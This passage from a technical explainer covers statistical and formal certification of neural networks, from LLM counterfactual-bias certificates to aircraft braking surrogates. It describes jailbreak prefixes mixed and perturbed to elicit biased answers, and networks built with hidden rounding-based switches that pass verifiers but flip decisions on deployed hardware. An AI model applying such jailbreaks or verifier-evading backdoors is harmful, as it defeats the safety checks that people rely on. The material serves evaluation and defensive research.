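Suppose one of 1,000 pairs reveals a violation, the developer retrains on it, and the new network passes all 1,000. The formula would again give 0.3%, but it no longer applies, because its derivation assumes that the tester draws the pairs independently of the network. Here, the developer has adjusted the network to pass these pairs, so it is likely to pass them however it behaves on others. In the extreme case, a network could memorise acceptable answers for the 1,000 pairs and fail on almost all others.

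The developer therefore needs 1,000 new pairs that played no part in training. Even with new pairs, a developer who keeps retraining and testing may end up with a network that passed by chance. Suppose every retrained network has a failure rate of 0.3%. Each has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 fresh tests, but if the developer tries 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The same selection effect makes the lunar-landing policies that Christakis and colleagues picked for their low violation counts look better than they are.

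Dividing the 5% risk of error between the attempts solves this. With 20 planned attempts, each gets 0.25%, and the bound rises from 3/N to about 6/N. If the number of attempts isn't fixed in advance, the developer can use the sequence with which Ahmadian and Torfah divide the risk over an unlimited number of evaluations. Attempt j gets a fraction 6/(π²j²) of the 5%, and these fractions never add up to more than 1. The bound is then about 3.5/N for the first attempt and 8.1/N for the tenth.

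### Multi-level splitting for rare failures

Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If one perturbation in 10 billion changes a network's decision, a tester needs about 10 billion runs to expect one failure. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) estimate such rates with multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more likely ones.

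They measure how close a perturbed image is to a failure by its margin, the highest score of any rival class minus the score of the original class. A positive margin means that the decision has changed. For one image, the method works like this:

1. Draw 200 random perturbations within the allowed distance and compute their margins.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest margins, and set a new level just below them.
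3. Make modified copies of the survivors until there are 200 perturbations again, accepting only changes that stay above the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches 0.

Each round keeps about a tenth of the perturbations, so ten rounds correspond to a failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁰. The method takes thousands of runs instead of billions and produces real counterexamples.

Li and colleagues also need a source of images. For handwritten characters, they use a probabilistic program, which makes random choices in a fixed hierarchy, with probabilities learned from examples. Given one of 50 character classes, it produces a new character that looks handwritten. The distribution of its outputs defines which inputs count as meaningful. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen lacked such a formal description, so their proofs had to cover noise as well.

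Splitting is too slow to run on every character, so Li and colleagues ran it on 60 and used the results to calibrate a quick prediction for the rest, based on the average and spread of 200 margins per character. A character's local failure rate is the share of perturbations that change the decision. The table shows the share of characters whose local failure rate is at most the value in the column heading. The figures after ± are standard deviations over 30 repetitions.

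| Method | Characters | Seconds | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 7,357 | 96.7% ± 4.5 | – | – |
| Splitting only | 70 | 7,262 | 94.9% ± 2.7 | 87.6% ± 3.5 | 76.4% ± 4.7 |
| Splitting and prediction | 800 | 6,878 | 95.0% ± 0.4 | 86.4% ± 0.9 | 73.5% ± 2.8 |

For about a quarter of the characters, more than one perturbation in 10¹⁵ changes the decision. Plain sampling couldn't detect failures this rare. Li and colleagues argue that a small rate is tolerable because defences that add random noise can handle it. This seems reasonable for accidental noise, but an attacker who searches for failures might find one, however rare.

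These figures are estimates, not formal guarantees. The prediction assumes that margins are roughly normally distributed and that the relationship found in 60 characters holds for the other 740. Even if the local rates were exact, a standard bound for 800 characters would still leave an uncertainty of ±4.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues also suggest adding the counterexamples to the training data, but they did not retrain a network to test this.

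### Averages and worst cases

Some hyperproperties concern averages, such as a limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates. No fixed number of runs can prove a violation of such a limit, but sampling can estimate the gap. Ahmadian and Torfah's language for quantitative hyperproperties replaces "for all runs" with an average, a maximum or a minimum over runs. A limit on the approval gap becomes

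|average approval in group A − average approval in group B| ≤ λ.

The method was tested on security problems rather than neural networks. In one, a chat server's running time must not reveal its secret key, so the probability of finishing within a given number of steps should be the same for two different keys. The estimated difference at 50 steps was 17 percentage points, which confirmed a known leak. The method needed 203,008 runs to estimate the difference to within one percentage point, and would need 8,122 to estimate it to within five. A bank could estimate its approval gap with the same numbers of runs.

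This takes many more runs than the 3/N bound, which certifies a failure rate below 1% when all 300 runs pass. The general estimate has to work for any failure rate, and its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

Maxima are harder to estimate, because the largest value in a sample never exceeds the true maximum. Ahmadian and Torfah look at how quickly the highest sampled values thin out, fit a curve to them and calculate where the curve ends. In their largest test, on the power consumption of a simulated chip, they estimated a worst-case leak of 21.23 millivolts after 341 million samples. The true value was 22.0, within their tolerance of 4. The approach assumes that the tail of the distribution is smooth enough for the curve to fit. The fitted curve does not reflect a dip in a credit score that no sample has hit.

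### Counterfactual bias in language models

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies statistical certification to a hyperproperty of language models. If two prompts differ only in a demographic term, such as "man" or "woman", the two answers must show no bias when compared. The definition excludes questions for which the term is relevant, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent.

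Nobody can test every prompt. By the researchers' estimate, there are about 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ prompts that fit into a context of 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. They also expect that some prompt will always produce a biased answer, so they ask how often this happens. Their method, LLMCert-B, computes each certificate in five steps:

1. Take a pair of prompts, for example two requests to complete a sentence about a profession, one about a man and one about a woman.
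2. Draw a random prefix and put the same prefix in front of both.
3. Run the model on each prompt.
4. Let an automatic detector classify the pair of answers as biased or unbiased.
5. Repeat with 50 prefixes, and compute a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased pair.

The prefixes came from three distributions. The first consists of 100 random tokens. The second starts from a jailbreak, a text written to bypass a model's safety training. The program inserts each instruction from another jailbreak with 20% probability and replaces each token with a random one with 1% probability. The third adds small random changes to the model's numerical representation of the jailbreak, which requires access to the model's internals.

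The table shows gender-bias results on 250 pairs of prompts. The first two columns give the share of unbiased pairs in ordinary tests, and the others give the average lower and upper bounds of the certificates.

| Model | No prefix | Original jailbreak | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks | Jailbreak with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% | 30–52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% | – |
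| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% | – |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% | – |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9% | 89.4% | 93–100% | 90–99% | 73–89% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.8% | 99.7% | 93–100% | 91–100% | 93–100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% | – |

These models are now old, but the results show how much a certificate depends on its prompt distribution. At least 92% of Mistral's answers are unbiased after random tokens, but at most 42% are after mixed jailbreaks. Neither figure is a good guide to everyday use, because the researchers rewrote the jailbreak to encourage biased answers, so the certificates measure how well a model resists requests for bias.

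On 48 statements of racial stereotypes, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93–100% with mixed jailbreaks. Some of this success came from refusals, which the detector counts as unbiased, so a model that refused every prompt would get a perfect certificate.

### What 50 samples and an imperfect detector can support

Many entries in the table are close to 93–100%, which is the best interval that 50 samples can produce. Even a model with no biased pairs gets a lower limit of 92.9%, so the certificates can't distinguish a model that is never biased from one that is biased 5% of the time. Chaudhary and colleagues chose 50 because the limits changed little with more samples, but they checked this on Mistral, which is often biased. For a model that is rarely biased, more samples would keep tightening the bound. A certificate takes one to two minutes for a reasonably fast model, so using about 300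 samples would take roughly ten minutes. If all of them passed, that would be enough to certify a bias rate below 1%.

The averages also hide differences between prompts, which the individual certificates would show. A model could produce biased responses after nearly every prefix for a few professions and never for the rest, and still have a high average.

The detector is a larger problem. For gender, it uses a classifier that scores how favourably a text describes someone, and flags a pair if the scores differ enough or if either text scores as strongly biased. Chaudhary and colleagues had three people judge each of 490 pairs of answers. The detector's result matched the majority judgment for 76% of the pairs. The majority considered 93% of the flagged pairs biased, but the detector flagged only 50% of the pairs that the majority considered biased. These figures imply that the majority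 considered about 45% of all pairs biased, while the detector flagged about 24%.

Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds make the models look less biased than they are, but say that combining many samples often smooths out the detector's errors. That works for random errors, but not if the detector consistently misses half of the biased pairs. More samples only give a more precise estimate of how often the detector flags a pair. If it flags none of 50 pairs, the one-sided upper bound on the rate of flagged pairs is 5.8%. If it also misses half of the biased pairs, the bound on the rate of biased pairs is about 12%.

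The results are also harder to interpret because, at the settings used, the same prompt can produce different answers, so two answers may differ for reasons unrelated to gender or race. The race detector flags a set of answers if the model agrees with a stereotype about some groups but not others. If a model agreed or disagreed at random with equal probability, two answers would conflict half the time and three answers three-quarters of the time. When the researchers increased the number of racial groups from two to three, Mistral's interval for the noisy jailbreak fell from 46–73% to 20–46%, and they attribute part of the fall to this effect.

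Sending the same prompt twice would show how much the answers disagree without any demographic change. *Compared to What?* (2026) is about the choice of baseline for such comparisons. Changing how randomly Mistral chose its words made little difference to its average bounds, which is some evidence that randomness isn't the main cause of the gender results.

### Certificates for other requirements

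Researchers have since written similar certificates for reading comprehension, harmful multi-turn conversations and AI agents' choice of tools. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying these as well as counterfactual bias. A Lumos program describes the possible prompts as a graph and samples parts of it at random. For a conversation, each node is a question, edges connect related questions, and a random path becomes a sequence of questions to the model. The language makes the distribution of prompts explicit, so other developers can inspect or change it.

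Certificates can also establish that a model is unsafe. The vision-language model Qwen-VL gave unsafe or incorrect responses at least 90% of the time when asked for driving advice in scenes with a right turn in the rain. Safety and correctness here are ordinary properties rather than hyperproperties, since one response is enough to show a failure.

Another Lumos experiment combines sampling with proof. For each sampled prompt, a verifier called Beaver computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the model reveals a private email address, across all the answers it might generate. A statistical estimate then extends the result from the sampled prompts to the whole distribution. With 95% confidence, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing the address under adversarial prompts. Beaver's bounds remove the uncertainty about which answer the model gives,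 but the claim about unseen prompts still depends on sampling.

### How far proofs are from language models

For a given bound and confidence, a statistical certificate needs the same number of tests whatever the model's size. Size matters much more for verifiers, and the largest network in SABRE's experiments had 9,518 neurons. Parameter counts are easier to compare with language models. A fully connected digit classifier like SABRE's, with 1,034 neurons, has fewer than a million parameters. Mistral 7B has at least 7,000 times as many, and Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 2026 model with 30 billion parameters, has at least 30,000 times as many.

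The computation required also grows faster than these ratios suggest. Fukuda and colleagues solve a linear program that represents every unit three times, once in each copy of the network and once as a difference between the copies, and the verifier may have to solve it again for thousands of cases. A language model runs once for every token of its answer, so a relational proof about two 100-token answers would have to cover about 200 connected runs of the network.

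Size is only part of the explanation, though. Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz networks, whose guarantee comes from their architecture, have up to 2 billion parameters, half as many as Qwen-3. But those networks classify images, for which a small change has a clear numerical meaning. A language model would need a different architecture and a useful definition of which changes to a text should not change its answer.

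Chaudhary and colleagues give further reasons for using statistics in both of their papers. Verifiers need access to a model's parameters, which companies keep private for many leading models, and the verifiers' bounds become too loose on large networks. The Lumos paper calls black-box statistical certification the strongest attainable guarantee for models in real use. This is fair for most current models, though Beaver shows that exact methods can already help establish part of a guarantee.

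### Does training make language models more consistent?

A developer who finds biased pairs could add them to the training data, or train on many paraphrases and versions with different demographic terms. LLMCert-B would be a good way to measure whether the model then becomes more consistent on prompts it has not seen, but Chaudhary and colleagues did not retrain any model on the failures they found.

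Their results offer some indirect evidence about augmentation, though it is unclear whether OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on the original jailbreak, a text that had circulated publicly. GPT-4 was 99.9% unbiased with that jailbreak but only 80–96% unbiased with random mixtures based on it, so its resistance to one known prompt didn't carry over fully to variations. In some cases, the mixtures worked less well than the original. On the racial stereotypes, Vicuna 13B was 76.2% unbiased with the original and 92–100% unbiased with the mixtures.

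Consistency training addresses the problem more directly by teaching a model to respond in the same way to a prompt and to a version with an irrelevant change. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) pursues this aim for counterfactual changes. It cites a 2025 paper by Irpan, Turner and colleagues whose title reports that consistency training "helps stop sycophancy and jailbreaks", where sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a model also gives equivalent answers to paraphrases, or to matching prompts about men and women.

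The labelling problem also arises here. If the irrelevant change is an added jailbreak, the model's answer to the plain prompt can serve as the target. In a counterfactual pair, neither prompt is the plain one, so the developer must decide which answer to use as the target. If both answers contain a stereotype, making them identical would satisfy a requirement that the answers be equal without removing the stereotype.

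To test augmentation properly, a developer would compute one certificate before training and another afterwards, each time using new prompts from the same distribution. Fifty samples would often be too few. A model that improved from 45 unbiased pairs out of 50 to all 50 would have intervals of 78–97% and 93–100%, which overlap. Testing on a second distribution, with kinds of prefixes or phrasings absent from the training data, would show whether the model had learned the general rule or only the variations in that data.

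## An aircraft braking estimator and the limits of a proof

Many neural networks used in engineering are small enough for today's verifiers, though language models are far too large. Airbus, for example, has studied small networks that estimate how much runway a landing aircraft needs. Researchers have checked such networks against several hyperproperties, and the results show that making an aircraft safe takes much more than a proof about its network.

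### Why use a network?

About 20% of air transport accidents are runway excursions during landing, according to *Abstract Interpretation-Based Certification of Hyperproperties for High-Stakes Machine Learning Software* (Urban, 2024). A warning system can help by comparing the predicted landing distance with the runway length and advising the pilots to go around (break off the landing and try again) if the runway is too short.

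Manufacturers already have physical models that predict this distance, but these models usually need too much memory and computing time to run on board, according to Ducoffe's (2022) Airbus slides, *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*. Engineers therefore run the physical model many times on the ground and train a small network, called a surrogate, to imitate it.

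Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* gives the simplest example, a toy network. Its six inputs are weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has four hidden layers of three ReLU units, and its last layer compares a predicted distance with the runway length. The results come only from lecture slides, and they are better evidence of how the method works than of how it would perform on a real aircraft system. The slides print all the network's weights, so anyone can recalculate its outputs.

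### Does the decision depend on altitude?

Urban first checks an ordinary property: on a runway of length 2,500 (presumably in metres), the advice is always to land. The method is abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single numbers and produces an over-approximation of its results. Urban compares four ways of representing these sets. Converted into distances, the results are:

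| Representation | Upper limit on the predicted distance | Property proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits for each value | 5,586 | No |
| Fixed limits plus exact formulas where possible | 5,586 | No |
| Sloping limits (DeepPoly) | 3,212 | No |
| Exact formulas and DeepPoly combined | 2,165 | Yes |

The combined method keeps the tighter limit from either representation at each step. The true maximum, calculated from the printed weights, is 1,864.15.

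The hyperproperty is that changing only the altitude must not change the decision. On the 2,500 runway it holds trivially, because every decision is to land. Urban checks it for a runway of 1,864:

1. Divide the ranges of the other five inputs into boxes, and let the altitude take any value.
2. Analyse each box. If all its inputs receive the same decision, altitude makes no difference there.
3. In the remaining boxes, record which ReLU units are active, inactive or undecided, and group boxes with the same pattern.
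4. For each pattern, work backwards from each decision to the inputs that could lead to it. If the same values of the other five inputs can lead to both decisions, report a possible violation.

The third step saves a lot of work, since reasoning backwards through all 12 units without it could produce 4,096 cases.

With boxes of width 1, the combined method could analyse 90.6% of the input space, equivalent to 29 of 32 boxes, compared with 46.9% for fixed limits alone. With boxes half as wide, the combined method covered 100% in about two seconds. But smaller boxes don't always produce tighter limits. In one case, DeepPoly's limits on an output widened from −1,362 and 3,886 for a large box to −2,159 and 4,480 for a smaller box inside it.

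Covering 100% of the input space means that the analysis finished, not that the property holds. The analysis found a counterexample consisting of two landings, one at the lowest altitude and one at the highest. Both have the highest weight, temperature, speed and wind value and the lowest slope value. Using the printed weights, the predicted distance is 1,656 for the first landing and 1,864.15 for the second. The second distance is 0.15 longer than the runway, so the decision changes from landing to going around.

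Random testing would almost certainly miss this, because every violation includes a landing very close to that corner of the input space. Fewer than one in 10²³ random pairs that differ only in altitude would reveal a violation. But a tester who tried all 64 combinations of extreme values would find it immediately.

### Worse brakes must not shorten the distance

*Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) studied monotonicity in a more realistic braking network, with 15 inputs and hidden layers of 30 and 29 units. Ten of the inputs describe the state of the aircraft's four brakes. Engineers rank the possible states of each brake, from best to worst, as normal, altered, emergency mode, burst and released. If at least one brake gets worse and none gets better, the predicted distance must not fall.

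The slope-based check described under monotonicity doesn't suit this rule, because no state exists between "burst" and "released". The network's output could dip between the two numbers that represent these states and still be correct for both. Ducoffe and colleagues therefore use two copies of the network and compare pairs of brake states.

They divide the inputs into regions and use a solver to check whether any pair in each region violates the rule and whether any pair obeys it. If no pair violates it, the rule holds throughout the region. If no pair obeys it, the whole region counts as a violation. If the solver finds both kinds of pair, they split the region and repeat the checks.

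The analysis put the share of the input space that violates the rule between 0.03% and 11.57% after the first round, and between 1.39% and 1.61% after five rounds. It took less than ten hours on a laptop.

So the network isn't monotone, but this result is much more useful than a single counterexample because it shows engineers where the violations are, and the aircraft could switch to a conventional calculation in those regions. The percentage is harder to interpret, because it gives rare combinations of brake failures the same weight as a landing with four working brakes.

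### Predictions that must never be too short

A surrogate network that always predicts half the true braking distance is monotone but dangerous, so the surrogate must also never predict a shorter distance than the reference model. This requirement is not a hyperproperty, because comparing one run of the network with one run of the reference model is enough to detect a violation.

Ducoffe's slides describe a statistical approach, which an earlier paper, *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, also applies to braking distance. After ordinary training on 544,000 examples, the network's predicted distance was too short in about 55% of tests. The approach adds the same amount to every prediction, enough to cover the largest shortfall in a separate set of 181,000 examples.

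Ducoffe's bound holds for every possible added amount at once, so the developer can use those examples both to choose the amount and to certify the result, which normally wouldn't be valid. The bound guarantees that at most 0.04% of predictions are too short, with a one-in-a-billion risk that it is wrong. The mean squared error rose from about 5 to at least 94.

*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) uses monotonicity to replace the statistical bound with a proof. Its reference model f describes an aircraft phenomenon with six inputs and never falls when an input rises. Suppose that the network N is monotone too. Divide the input space into cells, and let l be a cell's lowest corner and u its highest. For every x in the cell,

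N(x) ≥ N(l) and f(x) ≤ f(u).

If N(l) is at least f(u) in every cell, N(x) is never below f(x). A finite number of checks therefore proves the property for infinitely many inputs. The developer can train the network on these corner values, but the guarantee comes from monotonicity and the final checks.

This guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. In Ducoffe's comparison, an ordinary network had a typical error of 3.3, while the network with the guarantee had one of 445.7. Overestimates don't cause overruns, but overestimates this large would cause many unnecessary go-arounds. The proof also depends on the reference model being monotone.

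### A proof is not an approval

All these guarantees are mathematical certificates. Regulatory certification is instead a decision by an aviation authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that an aircraft and its systems are safe enough to fly. The authority considers the whole system, so it may accept a network with known faults if the system detects dangerous situations and switches to another method. A network may also be useless despite a perfect proof if its speed sensor fails.

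The abstract of Urban's talk calls the use of formal methods to certify critical software "well established in industry", and Ducoffe says Airbus uses them to check embedded programs for errors such as division by zero. Machine learning is harder to fit into the certification process because the existing standards assume that engineers wrote the program.

Under EASA's first guidance on machine learning, from 2021, developers should, among other things, verify the system against its written requirements, show that the model is robust throughout its intended range of use, and provide a guarantee about how well it generalises to new data. A proof of monotonicity can help with the first of these objectives. The third concerns performance on data drawn from some distribution, so it calls for statistics.

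It is less clear how much weight an authority will give to a proof. *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* describes formal verification as a promising way to show compliance, and Ducoffe and colleagues expect it may become mandatory for monotonicity. Neither statement means that a proof can replace testing today. In March 2026, Dalla Corte's *Safety Process for AI-based Application* was still proposing a certification process for networks that predict numbers, designed to meet EASA's latest AI requirements.

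Ducoffe also notes that authorities require developers to over-approximate the conditions in which a system will operate. A proof that covers extra situations still holds for the real ones, but a statistical result that includes them can be misleading. Suppose a surrogate fails on 4% of realistic landings. If the developer adds an equal number of unrealistic landings that the surrogate handles correctly, the overall failure rate drops to 2%, even though the surrogate still fails on 4% of the realistic ones.

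### When the computer rounds

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that this rounding makes the deployed network a different mathematical object from the one the verifier analysed.

They give two examples. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. In the 64-bit format, the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters. In 64-bit arithmetic that rounds down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

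Rounding would be harmless for most braking predictions. Near 1,864, neighbouring numbers are only about 0.0001 apart in 32-bit format, but 1 apart in a 16-bit format. The counterexample's distance of 1,864.15 would therefore round to 1,864 in the 16-bit format, even if every earlier step were exact. That equals the runway length, so the decision would depend on how the programmer had handled ties.

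Szász and colleagues show that an attacker could exploit these differences. A sum that gives 0 on one computer and 1 on another can act as a hidden switch in a network. The network behaves well in exact arithmetic, so a verifier can correctly prove that it is safe, but on the target computer the switch flips the network's decisions. They built networks that respond to the precision or the order of operations, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Running the verifier with more digits doesn't help, because it still analyses the exact network rather than the deployed one.

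These networks were built to fool verifiers, so the experiments don't show how often rounding changes the decisions of an ordinary network. But there is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to such networks. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shanmugavelu and colleagues in which reordering operations was enough to produce adversarial inputs.

The order of operations can change between runs because graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, so two runs on identical inputs can give different results. This affects hyperproperties in particular, because the definitions in the first section assume that each input has only one possible run. Even the requirement that identical landings receive identical advice might fail, and a verifier that considers only one run per input could not detect the failure.

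An aircraft computer that always performs the same operations in the same order avoids most of this. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic can correctly bound the rounded result of a sum if the verifier knows which order gives the lowest or highest value, which is easy when there is only one order. They also mention that fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, might allow proofs that hold in deployment.

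A manufacturer could also verify the program, including its rounding, instead of the network's equations. Ducoffe warns that current tools mostly serve data scientists and give no assurance that a property still holds after engineers convert the network into embedded code. Tests on the aircraft's own computer cover few inputs, but they are valuable because they check the software and hardware that will fly.

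### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a program, so it can be wrong even about the exact network it checks. Ducoffe lists bugs in existing solvers among the obstacles to industrial use. Szász and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploited numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver. The braking analysis by Ducoffe and colleagues also uses a mixed-integer solver, so its result depends on the accuracy of that solver's arithmetic.

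Incorrect proofs are harder to spot than incorrect counterexamples. One remedy from earlier sections, using a separate program to check each proof certificate, catches errors that affect that proof, including programming errors. The other, a computer-checked proof of the method like the one for the core of TwoSafe, doesn't guarantee that the code follows the method.

Ordinary tests can also catch some of these errors. If a verifier reports that the predicted distance never exceeds 2,165, a single run of the estimator with a higher result disproves that claim.

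### Proving the wrong requirement

Even a flawless proof on the right computer only shows that the network meets the specification, which may itself be wrong. The altitude rule is an example of this risk. Urban refers to the altitude at which the overrun risk "is measured". If this means the aircraft's height when the system makes its prediction, the rule is sensible, because the runway needed doesn't depend on when the system calculates it. But an engineer might read "altitude" as the airport's elevation. The rule would then be wrong, because air is thinner at high airports, so aircraft touch down faster and need more runway.

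The "counterexample" would then show the network reacting correctly to altitude. A developer who added the pair to the training data with the same label for both landings would train the network to ignore a real danger. If the retraining succeeded, a verifier could prove that the network ignores the danger everywhere.

A specification can also leave something out. Neither the proof for the 2,500 runway nor the altitude analysis requires the predicted distance to rise with speed, although a faster aircraft needs more room to stop. In the toy network, with every other input at 0, the middle of its range, raising the scaled speed from 0.30 to 0.31 reduces the predicted distance from 94.5 to 87.4. This dip would not matter on a long runway, and no one would use a toy network in an aircraft. But a simple plot of distance against speed would reveal it, while a verifier would find it only if someone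 had specified how distance should change with speed.

Simulations and flight tests can also reveal problems that nobody thought to specify. The runway may be wet when the crew has been told it is dry, or the warning may come too late for the pilots to react. The reference model may also be wrong, in which case a surrogate that imitates it perfectly will make the same mistakes. A proof that compares the surrogate with the reference model can't detect any of these problems.

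A written specification at least makes its assumptions visible, which is a strong point in favour of formal methods. An expert on brakes can read that "released" ranks below "burst" and object if that is wrong for a particular aircraft. No one could find the same assumption by reading thousands of network weights. Test suites also depend on assumptions, such as which landings are realistic and what counts as a failure, but these are often harder to find because they are spread across the code that generates and checks the tests.

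Reviewers can miss mistakes, such as the one in Boetius and Leue's printed formula for monotonicity. Concrete examples can help reviewers catch them. A pilot may not notice that the word "altitude" is ambiguous, but can probably say whether two otherwise identical landings, one at sea level and one at a mountain airport, should receive the same advice.
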